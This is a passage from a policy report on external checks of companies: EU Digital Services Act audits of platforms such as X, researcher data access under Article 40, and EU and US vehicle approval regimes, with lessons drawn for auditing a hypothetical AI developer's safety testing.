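On other duties, FTI had too little evidence to establish whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and objectively, or whether X had kept the documents behind its risk assessments. FTI said it could collect less evidence because X considered some information commercially or legally privileged. Its overall opinion was negative, with failures in areas including the protection of minors, deceptive design, and the assessment and reduction of systemic risks.

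X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) followed a month later. X had already fixed a contact page that was hard to find, and it promised to add missing data to its next transparency report. It rejected FTI's recommendation to have an established, repeatable process for identifying deceptive designs. X replied that the law did not require this, that it had a process anyway, and that the Commission was already investigating the matter and might disagree with FTI. X said it would wait for the Commission's decision.

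The first audit reports had to be public by 28 November 2024, when the events they covered were up to fifteen months old. The auditors' names are blacked out in the public version of X's report. X's auditor, FTI, declined to attach documents proving its expertise because anyone could then circulate them. It offered to share them confidentially on written request.

### Two rounds of opinions

Nineteen services published audits in 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, carried out 17 of them. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that many of these firms already had relationships with the platforms. FTI and Holistic AI, a smaller firm that audited Wikipedia, carried out the other two audits. The reports ran to almost 3,000 pages, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes*.

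KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the fullest count of both rounds of audits. KPMG sells these audits, so its remark that outcomes are steadily improving calls for some caution, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
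| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall counts for 2024 are calculated from KPMG's percentages. An earlier article in *From regulation to reality* by KPMG's van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank (2024) gives 18 of 19 opinions as negative, probably because it included the two reports without an overall opinion. The percentages for individual duties appear to exclude those on which auditors reached no conclusion.

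The overall opinion is nearly useless for comparing platforms, because a platform that sent some notices late gets the same "negative" as one that failed to meet half of its legal obligations. Accountants normally distinguish an "adverse" opinion, which rejects the company's claim as a whole, from a "qualified" one, which accepts it apart from stated exceptions, but both count as negative in these audits. Some reports therefore use finer grades. For example, the 2025 audit of Google's app store separates partial compliance that the company has since corrected from partial compliance that it has not (Google, 2025).

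The conclusions on individual duties are more revealing. These are KPMG's figures for six of them in 2025, rounded:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the documents behind a risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Avoid deceptive design | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
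| Tell people promptly what became of their report of illegal content | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Give researchers access to public data | 67% | 10% | 0% | 24% |

Auditors failed 43% of platforms on sending prompt notices, which they could check by counting in a sample. They failed only 5% on assessing systemic risks, where they mostly gave the middle grade. It seems more likely that auditors hesitate to fail a client when they have nothing to count, although platforms may instead be better at assessing risks than at sending notices.

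Comparisons between years also need care. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024 but had the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025. Its auditor gave one grade to each article of the law, and KPMG applied that grade to every duty within the article, so a single failing could count several times.

The shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX, both designated as very large platforms in mid-2024, had published no audit by December 2025. If platforms keep to the usual timetable, most third-round reports will appear around the end of November 2026.

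### Duties under investigation

Many conclusions are missing because auditors did not judge a duty while the Commission was investigating the platform over it. The European Contact Group, a coalition of accounting firms that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, recommended this approach in many cases. The firms say that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received disclaimers on systemic risk.

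FTI does not appear to have followed this advice. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, but FTI still gave X negative conclusions on two of the systemic-risk duties. No other auditor in the first round gave any platform a negative conclusion on them.

X rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and then replaced FTI with BDO. Because BDO was a member of the group, X could expect it not to repeat those recommendations. Among the original 19 platforms, only AliExpress also changed its auditor between the rounds. A change can be innocent, and Albert acknowledges that some other EU rules require companies to rotate auditors to protect independence.

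BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 duties over about ten months. BDO declined to judge the ten that the European Commission was investigating, which included assessing and reducing systemic risks and avoiding deceptive design. For another 14, it examined only how X had designed its procedures, because nothing during the period had required X to use them. It graded the remaining 51 as positive or positive with comments.

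BDO gave X an overall opinion of "negative (qualified)" and said it would have been positive with comments without the ten duties left open. Auditors of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem and gave no overall opinion. A reader who saw only the overall results would therefore think that X had done worse than Facebook, even though BDO did not fail X on any duty it judged.

The firms are right that an auditor who signs "complied" while the Commission holds incriminating internal emails would mislead everyone who relied on the report. But auditors never know what evidence others hold, and they usually report what they found anyway. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) cites FTI as proof that auditors can do better. FTI wrote that it had seen no evidence of robust risk assessments by X, a statement that would remain true whatever the Commission decided.

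According to Albert, the Commission had not formally responded to the practice by December 2025. X postponed changes until the Commission ruled, and BDO declined to judge because there was no ruling yet.

### The Commission's decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). It found that X had breached three duties. Three months earlier, BDO had declined to judge X's compliance with any of the three.

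X sells a blue checkmark that marks an account as "verified". SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the Commission objected because anyone could buy one without X meaningfully checking who they were. FTI had also failed X on its duty to avoid deceptive design, but its reason was that X lacked a repeatable process for identifying such designs. FTI's summary of that finding does not mention the checkmark.

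Large platforms must maintain a public, searchable archive of the advertisements they show and who paid for each one. The Commission found that X's archive lacked essential data and put barriers in users' way. FTI had graded the archive's required contents as fully positive and the archive itself as positive with comments, suggesting better search functions.

The Commission found that X prevented researchers from collecting public data independently and obstructed those who applied for access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X had 90 working days to remedy this breach and the one concerning its archive.

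FTI therefore agreed with the Commission about deceptive design, though for a different reason, and disagreed about the archive. The Commission had announced its preliminary findings on all three duties in July 2024 (BABL AI, *EU Commission Identifies Preliminary Breaches of Digital Services Act by X*, 2024), about six weeks before FTI finished, so even the agreement was not an independent discovery.

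The mismatch suggests that FTI and the Commission were checking different things. An auditor can confirm that an archive has a field for the advertiser's name and still miss that researchers can't get usable data out of it. The mismatch doesn't prove that FTI was careless, because the archive may have changed during the two years of investigation, and EU courts can overturn the Commission's decisions.

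One case can't show how accurate DSA audits are in general, but this was the only one with a final Commission decision to compare with the auditors' conclusions, at least up to KPMG's count in January 2026. The Commission was also gathering its own evidence without waiting for auditors. By then it had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information, 15 of which had led to investigations.

### Who writes the criteria

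BDO's report makes X responsible for interpreting the law and for "developing benchmarks, as needed". It also warns that different acceptable benchmarks can produce materially different measurements. Deloitte found that platforms had interpreted the same terms differently. Comparing two platforms' grades may therefore not show whether the platforms behave differently.

A platform must assess the risks of any new feature likely to have a "critical impact" on systemic risks before launching it, but the law doesn't define the term. Albert found that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to assess a feature. To conclude that a platform should have assessed a particular feature, the auditors would have had to define "critical" themselves. They left that to the platform, which could then pass the next year's audit by following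 whatever policy it had written.

Auditors reply that somebody has to define the criteria for an audit. Their professional standards require such criteria, and an auditor that invented its own would be acting as a regulator. KPMG attributes the many "positive with comments" grades on systemic risk to the law's broad and subjective wording, and asks for more guidance. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), a study of how auditors could use content samples and legal analysis, also finds the framework ambiguous in several places.

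The Commission has responded in part by publishing guidance. In 2024, FTI objected that X simply accepted the age users gave, and it recommended proper age checks. X refused, arguing that few of its users were minors, that the technical standard FTI cited could require it to collect extra personal data contrary to the DSA, and that the Commission had not yet issued guidelines. The Commission issued them in July 2025, and according to KPMG's summary, a user's stated age is not sufficient under them. The guidelines are not binding, but KPMG expects auditors to adopt them as the main benchmark.

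BDO's audit covered a period that ended two weeks before those guidelines came out, and it graded X positive or positive with comments on the same duty. X's protections may have improved by then. If they had not, the change in grade would mean that BDO applied an easier test than FTI. Readers can only tell which explanation is right by comparing the criteria in the two reports.

Critics also object that auditors depend on evidence from the company. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined all 19 first-round reports and found significant problems with how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data. KPMG notes that reports were inconsistent about which tests the auditors had used, so outsiders often can't judge how reliable a "positive" conclusion is. A legal right to data also doesn't guarantee that auditors will receive it. When FTI audited X, the company claimed to have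 a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but never produced it.

Auditors found errors that outsiders could not have found. KPMG describes mismatches between platforms' internal data and their published transparency reports, and records missing from the Commission's public database of moderation decisions. At the clothing retailer Zalando, the auditors never considered the company's controls reliable enough to base an opinion on controls alone, so they also tested outcomes. Nearly all of these gains concern things that an auditor can count or compare.

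### Auditing a framework that the developer wrote

An auditor of Larch's developer would have less of an external standard to work from than a DSA auditor has. The DSA sets duties that platforms can interpret but not rewrite, whereas an AI developer writes both the commitments in its safety framework and the benchmarks for meeting them.

Suppose the developer's framework includes a promise of "strong safeguards" for any model that could help someone make a virus more contagious, and the developer takes this to mean refusing at least 95% of dangerous requests. Its model, Larch, refused 97%, so an honest auditor would have to find the developer compliant. If the developer had chosen 99.9%, the same model would have failed. A regulator could not tell from either finding whether failing to refuse the remaining 3% is tolerable.

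The DSA results also suggest that auditors would judge precise promises more strictly than vague ones. A developer's promise to finish its virus tests two weeks before every release is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate testing". Public audits could therefore push developers, some of which have already weakened their commitments, towards vaguer frameworks.

Regulators could reduce this incentive by setting some minimum benchmarks themselves, as the Commission did for age checks. Where regulators have set none, the auditor could print the developer's benchmark beside each conclusion and state whether it considers it adequate. The DSA's middle grade allows such remarks, although auditors have mostly used it on systemic risk to ask for clearer policies and better paperwork. A conclusion on each commitment would also be far more useful than an overall grade, which 19 of 23 platforms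 failed in 2025.

The dispute over open investigations has a fairly simple remedy. If an auditor discovers that Larch's developer skipped a promised test, rules could require the auditor to report that fact even when a regulator is already investigating, and to leave the legal conclusion to the regulator. Rules could also require a developer that replaces its auditor after a critical report to explain the change publicly.

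The yearly timetable is harder to fix. A fifteen-month delay between an event and its publication is tolerable for a slow-changing complaints procedure, but a frontier developer may release several models in that time, so customers might already be using Larch's successor when they read the audit of Larch's testing. A yearly audit is better suited to lasting arrangements, such as who has the power to delay a release, than to the test results of a single model.

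## Researchers' access to platform data

DSA auditors see a platform's internal records because the platform has hired them. Article 40 of the DSA also gives data access to regulators and independent researchers whom the platform did not choose. They may study topics ranging from election propaganda to unsafe products, as long as the work concerns systemic risks in the EU.

Researchers wanted a legal right to platform data because platforms had been withdrawing access they once offered voluntarily. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) mentions X's high charges for its API (the interface through which outside software requests data), Meta's closure of its CrowdTangle research tool, and TikTok's incomplete and buggy API.

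### Who may see what

Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 40 of the DSA, which Prighter reproduces, sets out separate routes for regulators and researchers to get platform data.

| Who seeks access | What they may see | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission, or the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base | Data needed to check compliance with the DSA, and explanations of how the platform's algorithms work and how it tests them | The regulator |
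| Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations | Data already public on the platform, in real time where technically possible | In practice, the platform |
| "Vetted" researchers at universities and similar bodies | Internal data needed for one specific project on systemic risk | The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base |

Regulators may use the platform data they obtain only to monitor compliance, but vetted researchers have more freedom to choose what they study. Researchers need not live in the EU as long as they study risks there, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*.

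The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for vetted researchers. It gives examples of data they could request, including what individual users saw, how the platform personalised their recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of a feature on different users. A/B tests are probably the closest thing a platform has to the internal tests behind a system card.

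### One request for TikTok's data

Researchers could apply for internal data from 28 October 2025, when the Commission's online portal opened. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied that day with a colleague to study Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which hidden influencer marketing and political livestreams on TikTok seemed to have given some candidates an unfair advantage. They asked for public posts that were hard to obtain because of problems with TikTok's API, and for internal data such as content users had reported and TikTok's enforcement guidelines.

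To help researchers write data requests, platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold. The catalogues need not be exhaustive, and researchers may ask for unlisted data, though they would first have to know or guess that it exists.

The team worked at two Dutch universities and applied through the Dutch coordinator, which gave a non-binding opinion. TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for the decision. The regulator oversees 15 of the 25 services under the DSA's strictest rules, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*.

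A coordinator normally has 80 working days either to send the platform a formal demand for the data, called a "reasoned request", or to explain to the researchers why it will not. Coimisiún na Meán refused on 19 February 2026, nearly four months after the team applied. Goanta and Iamnitchi report that they had failed five of the seven legal conditions:

- They had not proved their status as researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.
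- They had said too little about their independence from commercial interests.
- They had not shown that they could keep the data secure and confidential.
- They had not justified the data and the time frames that they asked for.
- They had not explained what they would publish and how they would protect personal data when they did.

The applicants mostly blame themselves. They prepared the application as they would a grant proposal, and now advise others to treat it as a legal procedure and involve university lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start. They also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance. But two members of the team had taken part in a pilot for Article 40, so less experienced applicants could easily make the same mistakes. A small university without specialist staff might struggle to apply at all.

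### From approval to publication

If Coimisiún na Meán had approved the request, it would also have decided how TikTok had to provide the data. A platform can send less sensitive data to the university. For sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where researchers can analyse the data but not remove it. The platform or a third party may run it. The operator must give each researcher a separate login, record all access and supply enough computing power for the project.

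TikTok would then have had 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it did not have the data or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or its protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It would have had to propose an alternative, and the coordinator would have had 15 days to rule on TikTok's request. Under the European Commission's regulation, commercial concerns can justify tighter conditions of access but not an automatic refusal.

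A platform that disagrees with the ruling can go to court or ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline mediation, and it makes the final decision if mediation fails. If everyone used the full time allowed, the initial decision and mediation would take 145 working days, or 29 weeks, and the objection and ruling another 30 days. The researchers would wait more than seven months before the platform had to supply any data, and longer if the coordinator extended its initial 80 days.

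The platform must supply the data with codebooks, which explain each variable, and changelogs, which record changes to the data or system. It may restrict standard analytical tools only if the reasoned request specifies this. The researchers must publish their results free of charge. Article 40 gives the platform no right to approve those results, although the conditions of access can include a non-disclosure agreement. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect other academics to have trouble checking the findings because the research team could not share the data.

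Under the regulation, the platform tells the coordinator within three working days that it has provided access, but nobody has to check that the files contain everything the request covered. A coordinator could check this by using its own powers to compare the files with the platform's internal records.

### Access since October 2025

Early demand was far below expectations. Coimisiún na Meán surveyed 116 researchers before the scheme opened, and 103 of them planned to apply within a year. Mason Hayes & Curran report that the regulator expected 602 requests from this group. Nearly seven months after the scheme opened, coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Some researchers may never have followed through on their plans, but the amount of legal work probably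 put others off.

The Commission said that coordinators were assessing the applications, but not how many they had granted or refused. It described its May 2026 meeting with platforms as a way to "facilitate the launch of the first requests", which suggests that few platforms, if any, had received one by then. So there is very little evidence of what internal data platforms will supply under Article 40.

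More evidence exists about access to public data, because that right took effect earlier. In October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok may have imposed burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). These findings are not final decisions, and the companies can contest them. Meta denied breaking the rules, and TikTok argued that the Commission's demands could conflict with EU privacy law.

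The same findings criticised Meta's tools for reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation decisions. Meta settled that part of the case on 30 November 2026 with binding commitments, which do not cover researchers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, says that the findings on researcher access remained unresolved. But The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that the Commission also issued two closing decisions that day, and does not mention researcher access among the matters still open. It is therefore unclear whether the findings on researcher access are still open.

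The TikTok investigation was still open in December 2025, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. In other cases, the Commission has accepted commitments from AliExpress and fined X, partly for obstructing researchers.

Researchers who want public data usually apply to the platform, which may have little interest in helping them. For internal data, they apply to a regulator, which has been slow and strict but must give reasons for refusing.

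### Half of Facebook's American users

Earlier voluntary projects show what can go wrong once researchers have the data. In 2018 the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily founded Social Science One to arrange academic access to company data. Through this project, Facebook released a dataset in early 2020 on how people had viewed and shared about 38 million web links. Facebook added random noise to the counts to make it very hard to work out what any individual had done.

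In September 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given researchers left out about half of its users in the United States. The American figures included only people whose activity gave a clear sign of their political leanings. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, had noticed that the dataset did not match a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

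For example, if 10% of politically active users saw a false story, compared with 2% of an equal number of other users, the true rate would be 6%, but a researcher using the dataset would report 10%. More data of the same kind would only make the wrong answer look more precise. The noise was easier to allow for, because Facebook had told researchers how much it had added.

Giglietto found the error because Facebook had published overlapping figures for another purpose. By then, researchers had worked with the dataset for about a year and a half. Better vetting or a more secure computer system would not have exposed the error.

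### An algorithm that changed during an experiment

Meta, Facebook's parent company, involved outside academics much more closely in its studies of the 2020 US election. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led a team of 17 academics who designed the studies with Meta's researchers. The academics registered their analysis plans in advance, took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the papers' content. Meta's staff handled the raw data.

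In an experiment that Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, some users saw the newest posts first instead of an algorithmic feed. The experiment lasted three months and involved about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes did not change significantly.

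Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In a *Science* article called "Independence by permission", he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but said that the arrangement should not be a model for future collaborations. The academics depended on Meta's staff to explain what data existed and how its systems worked, so they could easily miss questions an insider would have known to ask.

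In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues raised a separate problem, also in *Science*. Midway through the experiment, around the election, Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm to reduce misinformation about voter fraud. These changes reduced the misinformation that the comparison group saw in its normal, algorithmic feed. Readers of the original paper might therefore have concluded that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation, when the experiment had partly measured a temporary version.

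Guess and colleagues assigned users at random, so their experiment still fairly compared the chronological feed with the algorithm as it ran in those months. Facebook had also publicly announced some of the emergency measures at the time. The dispute is mainly about whether the result applies to other periods and how clearly the paper should have warned readers.

The same thing could happen with Larch. If its developer had measured the 97% refusal rate during two weeks when engineers were running an extra filter, the figure would be accurate for those two weeks and misleading afterwards. A researcher would need the history of changes to the system as well as the test results. The EU's requirement for changelogs could help, but only if the changelogs are complete.

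### What could carry over to AI developers' records

Vetting by a public body would be useful for AI, because a developer could not keep out a qualified critic. The body would need different expertise, though, because much of the DSA's vetting is about users' personal data, while the main danger in Larch's test records is information that could help someone make a virus. The condition of independence from commercial interests would also be awkward to apply, because many qualified testers have ties to the developers.

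Purpose limits would transfer more easily. A researcher studying Larch's refusals could receive the 1,500 requests and answers without getting the model or the company's business plans. The developer could object only on specified grounds and would have to offer an alternative.

Secure environments may be the most useful feature. Larch failed to refuse 45 of the 1,500 requests. Researchers could read those 45 answers inside the environment and publish how many gave real help, without publishing the answers. Readers would still have to trust the researchers' judgement of which answers helped, so a second team should be able to repeat the work in the same environment.

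A contested data request that took seven months would come too late to check an individual model's system card, as would a yearly audit. Article 40 also lets researchers choose what they study, so nobody would have to check any particular card. Academics have little to gain from counting a model's refusals again if they will probably confirm the company's count.

The largest difference is the source of the records. A platform's records come mostly from its users' activity, some of which outsiders can observe for themselves, whereas an AI developer creates its own test records and decides which runs to save. Researchers could recount the refusals in all 1,500 transcripts and still not know that four earlier runs had gone worse.

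To find runs that a developer left out, researchers would need something to compare the transcripts with, as Giglietto had when he compared Facebook's dataset with its public report. The developer's computing system may keep a log of every job its engineers start. If the log shows five runs of the virus test and the developer has supplied only one set of results, the researchers can ask for the other four. They would need access to the log itself, because a developer that had left out runs could leave them out of a summary too.

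## Approval and self-certification of vehicles

European authorities examine a new car model before anyone may sell it, while the United States lets manufacturers certify their own cars and relies on later checks. Regulators under both systems have long dealt with companies that hold most of the evidence about their own products. They now also regulate self-driving cars, whose makers have to argue, much as AI developers do, that a system is safe enough to release even though nobody can test it in every situation.

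### Approval before sale in Europe

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new car model in the EU applies to the approval authority of one member state, such as Germany's KBA, and submits a file of technical documents. A technical service then tests features such as the brakes, lights and crash protection. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* defines a technical service as a body that the approval authority has designated to test vehicles or to carry out assessments and inspections. If the results satisfy the authority, it issues a type-approval certificate, which every other member state must accept.

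The approval certificate covers a "type", a group of vehicles that share certain listed features. For each car it builds, the manufacturer signs a certificate of conformity, which declares that the car matches the approved type. The approval authority has to make sure that the cars the factory builds continue to match that type.

Technical services include several of Germany's TÜV companies, and manufacturers generally choose and pay them. This arrangement resembles the one that failed with PIP's breast implants, except that a public authority signs the vehicle certificate. The authority can assess a technical service itself or accept accreditation instead, according to European Accreditation's *Approval of motor vehicles*. For some requirements, it can designate the manufacturer's own accredited laboratory as a technical service.

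Manufacturers can also choose which country to apply in, so an authority that wants their business has a reason to be accommodating. After Volkswagen's emissions cheating exposed weak supervision, the EU added checks on cars already on sale. Each country must carry out at least one test a year for every 40,000 new vehicles it registers, with a minimum of five. According to the European Parliament's *Approval and market surveillance of motor vehicles and their trailers*, national authorities submit their plans for these checks to a joint forum, which also discusses reviews of their work. The Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules.

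### Self-certification and recall in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the US safety standards but does not approve cars. The manufacturer certifies that each car meets the standards and attaches a label saying so. NHTSA then buys some cars from ordinary dealers and pays laboratories to test them. The manufacturer doesn't know which cars NHTSA will buy, so it can't prepare special ones for the tests. However, NHTSA can afford to test only a small share of the models on sale.

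A failed test or a safety defect can lead to a recall, even if the car with the defect meets every standard. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and offer owners a free remedy. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative, demand internal documents and order a recall, which the manufacturer can challenge in court. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, sometimes under pressure from an investigation.

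This system depends heavily on what the manufacturer admits. In 2014 General Motors began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position and cut power to the engine and airbags. Some of its engineers had known about problems with the switch for about a decade. NHTSA staff had looked at crashes in which airbags failed to open but decided in 2007 not to investigate. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

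| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | An authority approves the type, relying on a technical service's tests | The manufacturer certifies its own cars |
| Who holds the evidence | The manufacturer, with the application file and test reports also in official hands | The manufacturer, unless NHTSA demands it or the law requires a report |
| Who can contradict the manufacturer | The technical service, the approval authority, other countries' authorities and the Commission | NHTSA, and injured people who sue |
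| What can follow | Refusal or withdrawal of approval, recall, fines | Recall, fines, damages |

Under European approval, someone other than the manufacturer checks a car before it goes on the road, but only against existing written requirements. A test of a new car might well have missed GM's faulty ignition switch. American regulators can act on a danger that no standard covers, but usually after people have encountered it on the road.

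### Why driverless cars need more than a test

In a standard crash test, engineers drive a car into a barrier at a set speed and measure the forces on a dummy. An automated driving system has to respond to cyclists, roadworks, police officers and combinations of these that no test engineer anticipated. A manufacturer could also tune the system to pass a fixed list of scenarios.

Test driving alone would take too long to show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated the distance required in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At a death rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is roughly e^(−rn). For that chance to fall to 5% at the human rate, n must be about 3 divided by r, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving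 day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance, all without a death, and a major software update could make the early miles irrelevant.

Even in a narrow driving test, the manufacturer decides a good deal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets tests for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. The car must stop for the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect and react to. The authority sets the pass mark and can add scenarios. But if it accepted an object the size of a ten-year-old, the standard tests would not check whether the car stops for a toddler.

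### Safety cases and management audits

The EU's 2022 rules on driverless vehicles (EUR-Lex) combine tests with a review of the manufacturer's documents, an assessment of how it manages safety and reports on the cars in use. New UN rules go further in the same direction. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told a UN meeting that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the safety case, the safety management system and monitoring in service (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

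A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The draft UN rules require claims, arguments and evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. For a hypothetical robotaxi, the main claim might be that it poses no unreasonable risk on mapped streets in one city. The manufacturer would divide this into smaller claims, for instance that the car can detect pedestrians at night and that it will stop safely if a sensor fails. It would support each claim with evidence from simulations, a test track or public roads.

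An assessor can challenge such an argument if the list of hazards is incomplete, the simulated pedestrians are easier to see than real ones, or the evidence for stopping safely all comes from dry roads. Under the draft UN rules, authorities can request demonstrations, audits or additional tests when they doubt the case, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

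The safety management system is the company's set of procedures for finding hazards, deciding who may stop a launch and learning from incidents. An auditor might pick one near miss and trace it from the first report to the software change meant to fix it. The audit has to cover the whole life of the driving system, according to UN News (2026), and the manufacturer must also show that its simulators and other test environments are credible. A good result would mean that the company can probably find and correct mistakes, but it would not show that the car drives well.

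Monitoring vehicles in service can show the authority that the safety case was wrong. If the manufacturer predicted one emergency stop per 10,000 trips and the cars make 20, either the prediction or the software needs correcting. The new rules also require the cars to record safety data, so investigators don't have to rely on the company's account of a crash.

All this evidence helps show whether an automated system meets the draft's requirement to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is vague, but courts and driving examiners have judged human drivers for more than a century, and road statistics show how often people crash.

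### The rules in 2026

On 24 June 2026, countries voted on two nearly identical texts of these rules under two treaties. Many reports say that the UN adopted the rules that day, which is only partly right. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote and supported the rules unanimously. Under that agreement, a car approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks.

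The United Nations (2026) formally notified the parties on 30 July. The regulation should come into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object within six months.

The United States, China and Canada voted for the other text, under a 1998 agreement that does not oblige countries to accept one another's approvals. Each country must now put the text through its own legislative or regulatory process. A country that decides it can't adopt the rules must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the software company AUTOCRYPT, points out that a country can apply this text through self-certification, so an American manufacturer might write a safety case that no authority approves before sale.

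Under the 1958 agreement's system of mutual recognition, a great deal depends on the authority that first approves a car. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on authorities' competencies also applied to countries that receive approved cars. GlobalAutoRegs records the British representative's answer that it applied only to the authority granting approval. Two authorities could easily disagree about what makes a safety case adequate, and their shared guidance is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 as its possible adoption date.

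Since 2022 the EU has let manufacturers register up to 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year. This cap means a mistaken approval would put relatively few vehicles on the road. The Commission is now starting to lift the cap, first for cars that drive themselves only when parking.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and a company remains responsible for how the vehicle drives once it is approved. Inspectors can investigate incidents to learn what went wrong, without assigning blame. Companies commit a crime if they give the government false safety information or withhold information it requires, and the penalties increase if someone dies or is seriously injured. The government plans to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027. *UN automated driving regulation*, by the lawyer Gardner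 (2026), predicts that the UN rules will make it easier to deploy these vehicles in Britain.

No US federal standard sets how well an automated system must drive. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examines how 81 existing standards apply to automated vehicles. In July 2026, NHTSA invited comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). For now, the agency relies mainly on its recall powers and on a 2021 order that requires companies to report crashes.

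Under the version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order that took effect in June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash of an automated vehicle that causes a death, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. It must report less serious crashes monthly. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to keep their crash descriptions confidential. The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drove, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports alone.

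### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and drove off. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over, as it would after an ordinary collision, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

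Cruise had the car's video, and by the next morning more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging. That day, Cruise staff met officials from the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), planning to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, and poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA. It told journalists mainly about the driver who had fled, and some journalists saw a video that ended before the car moved again.

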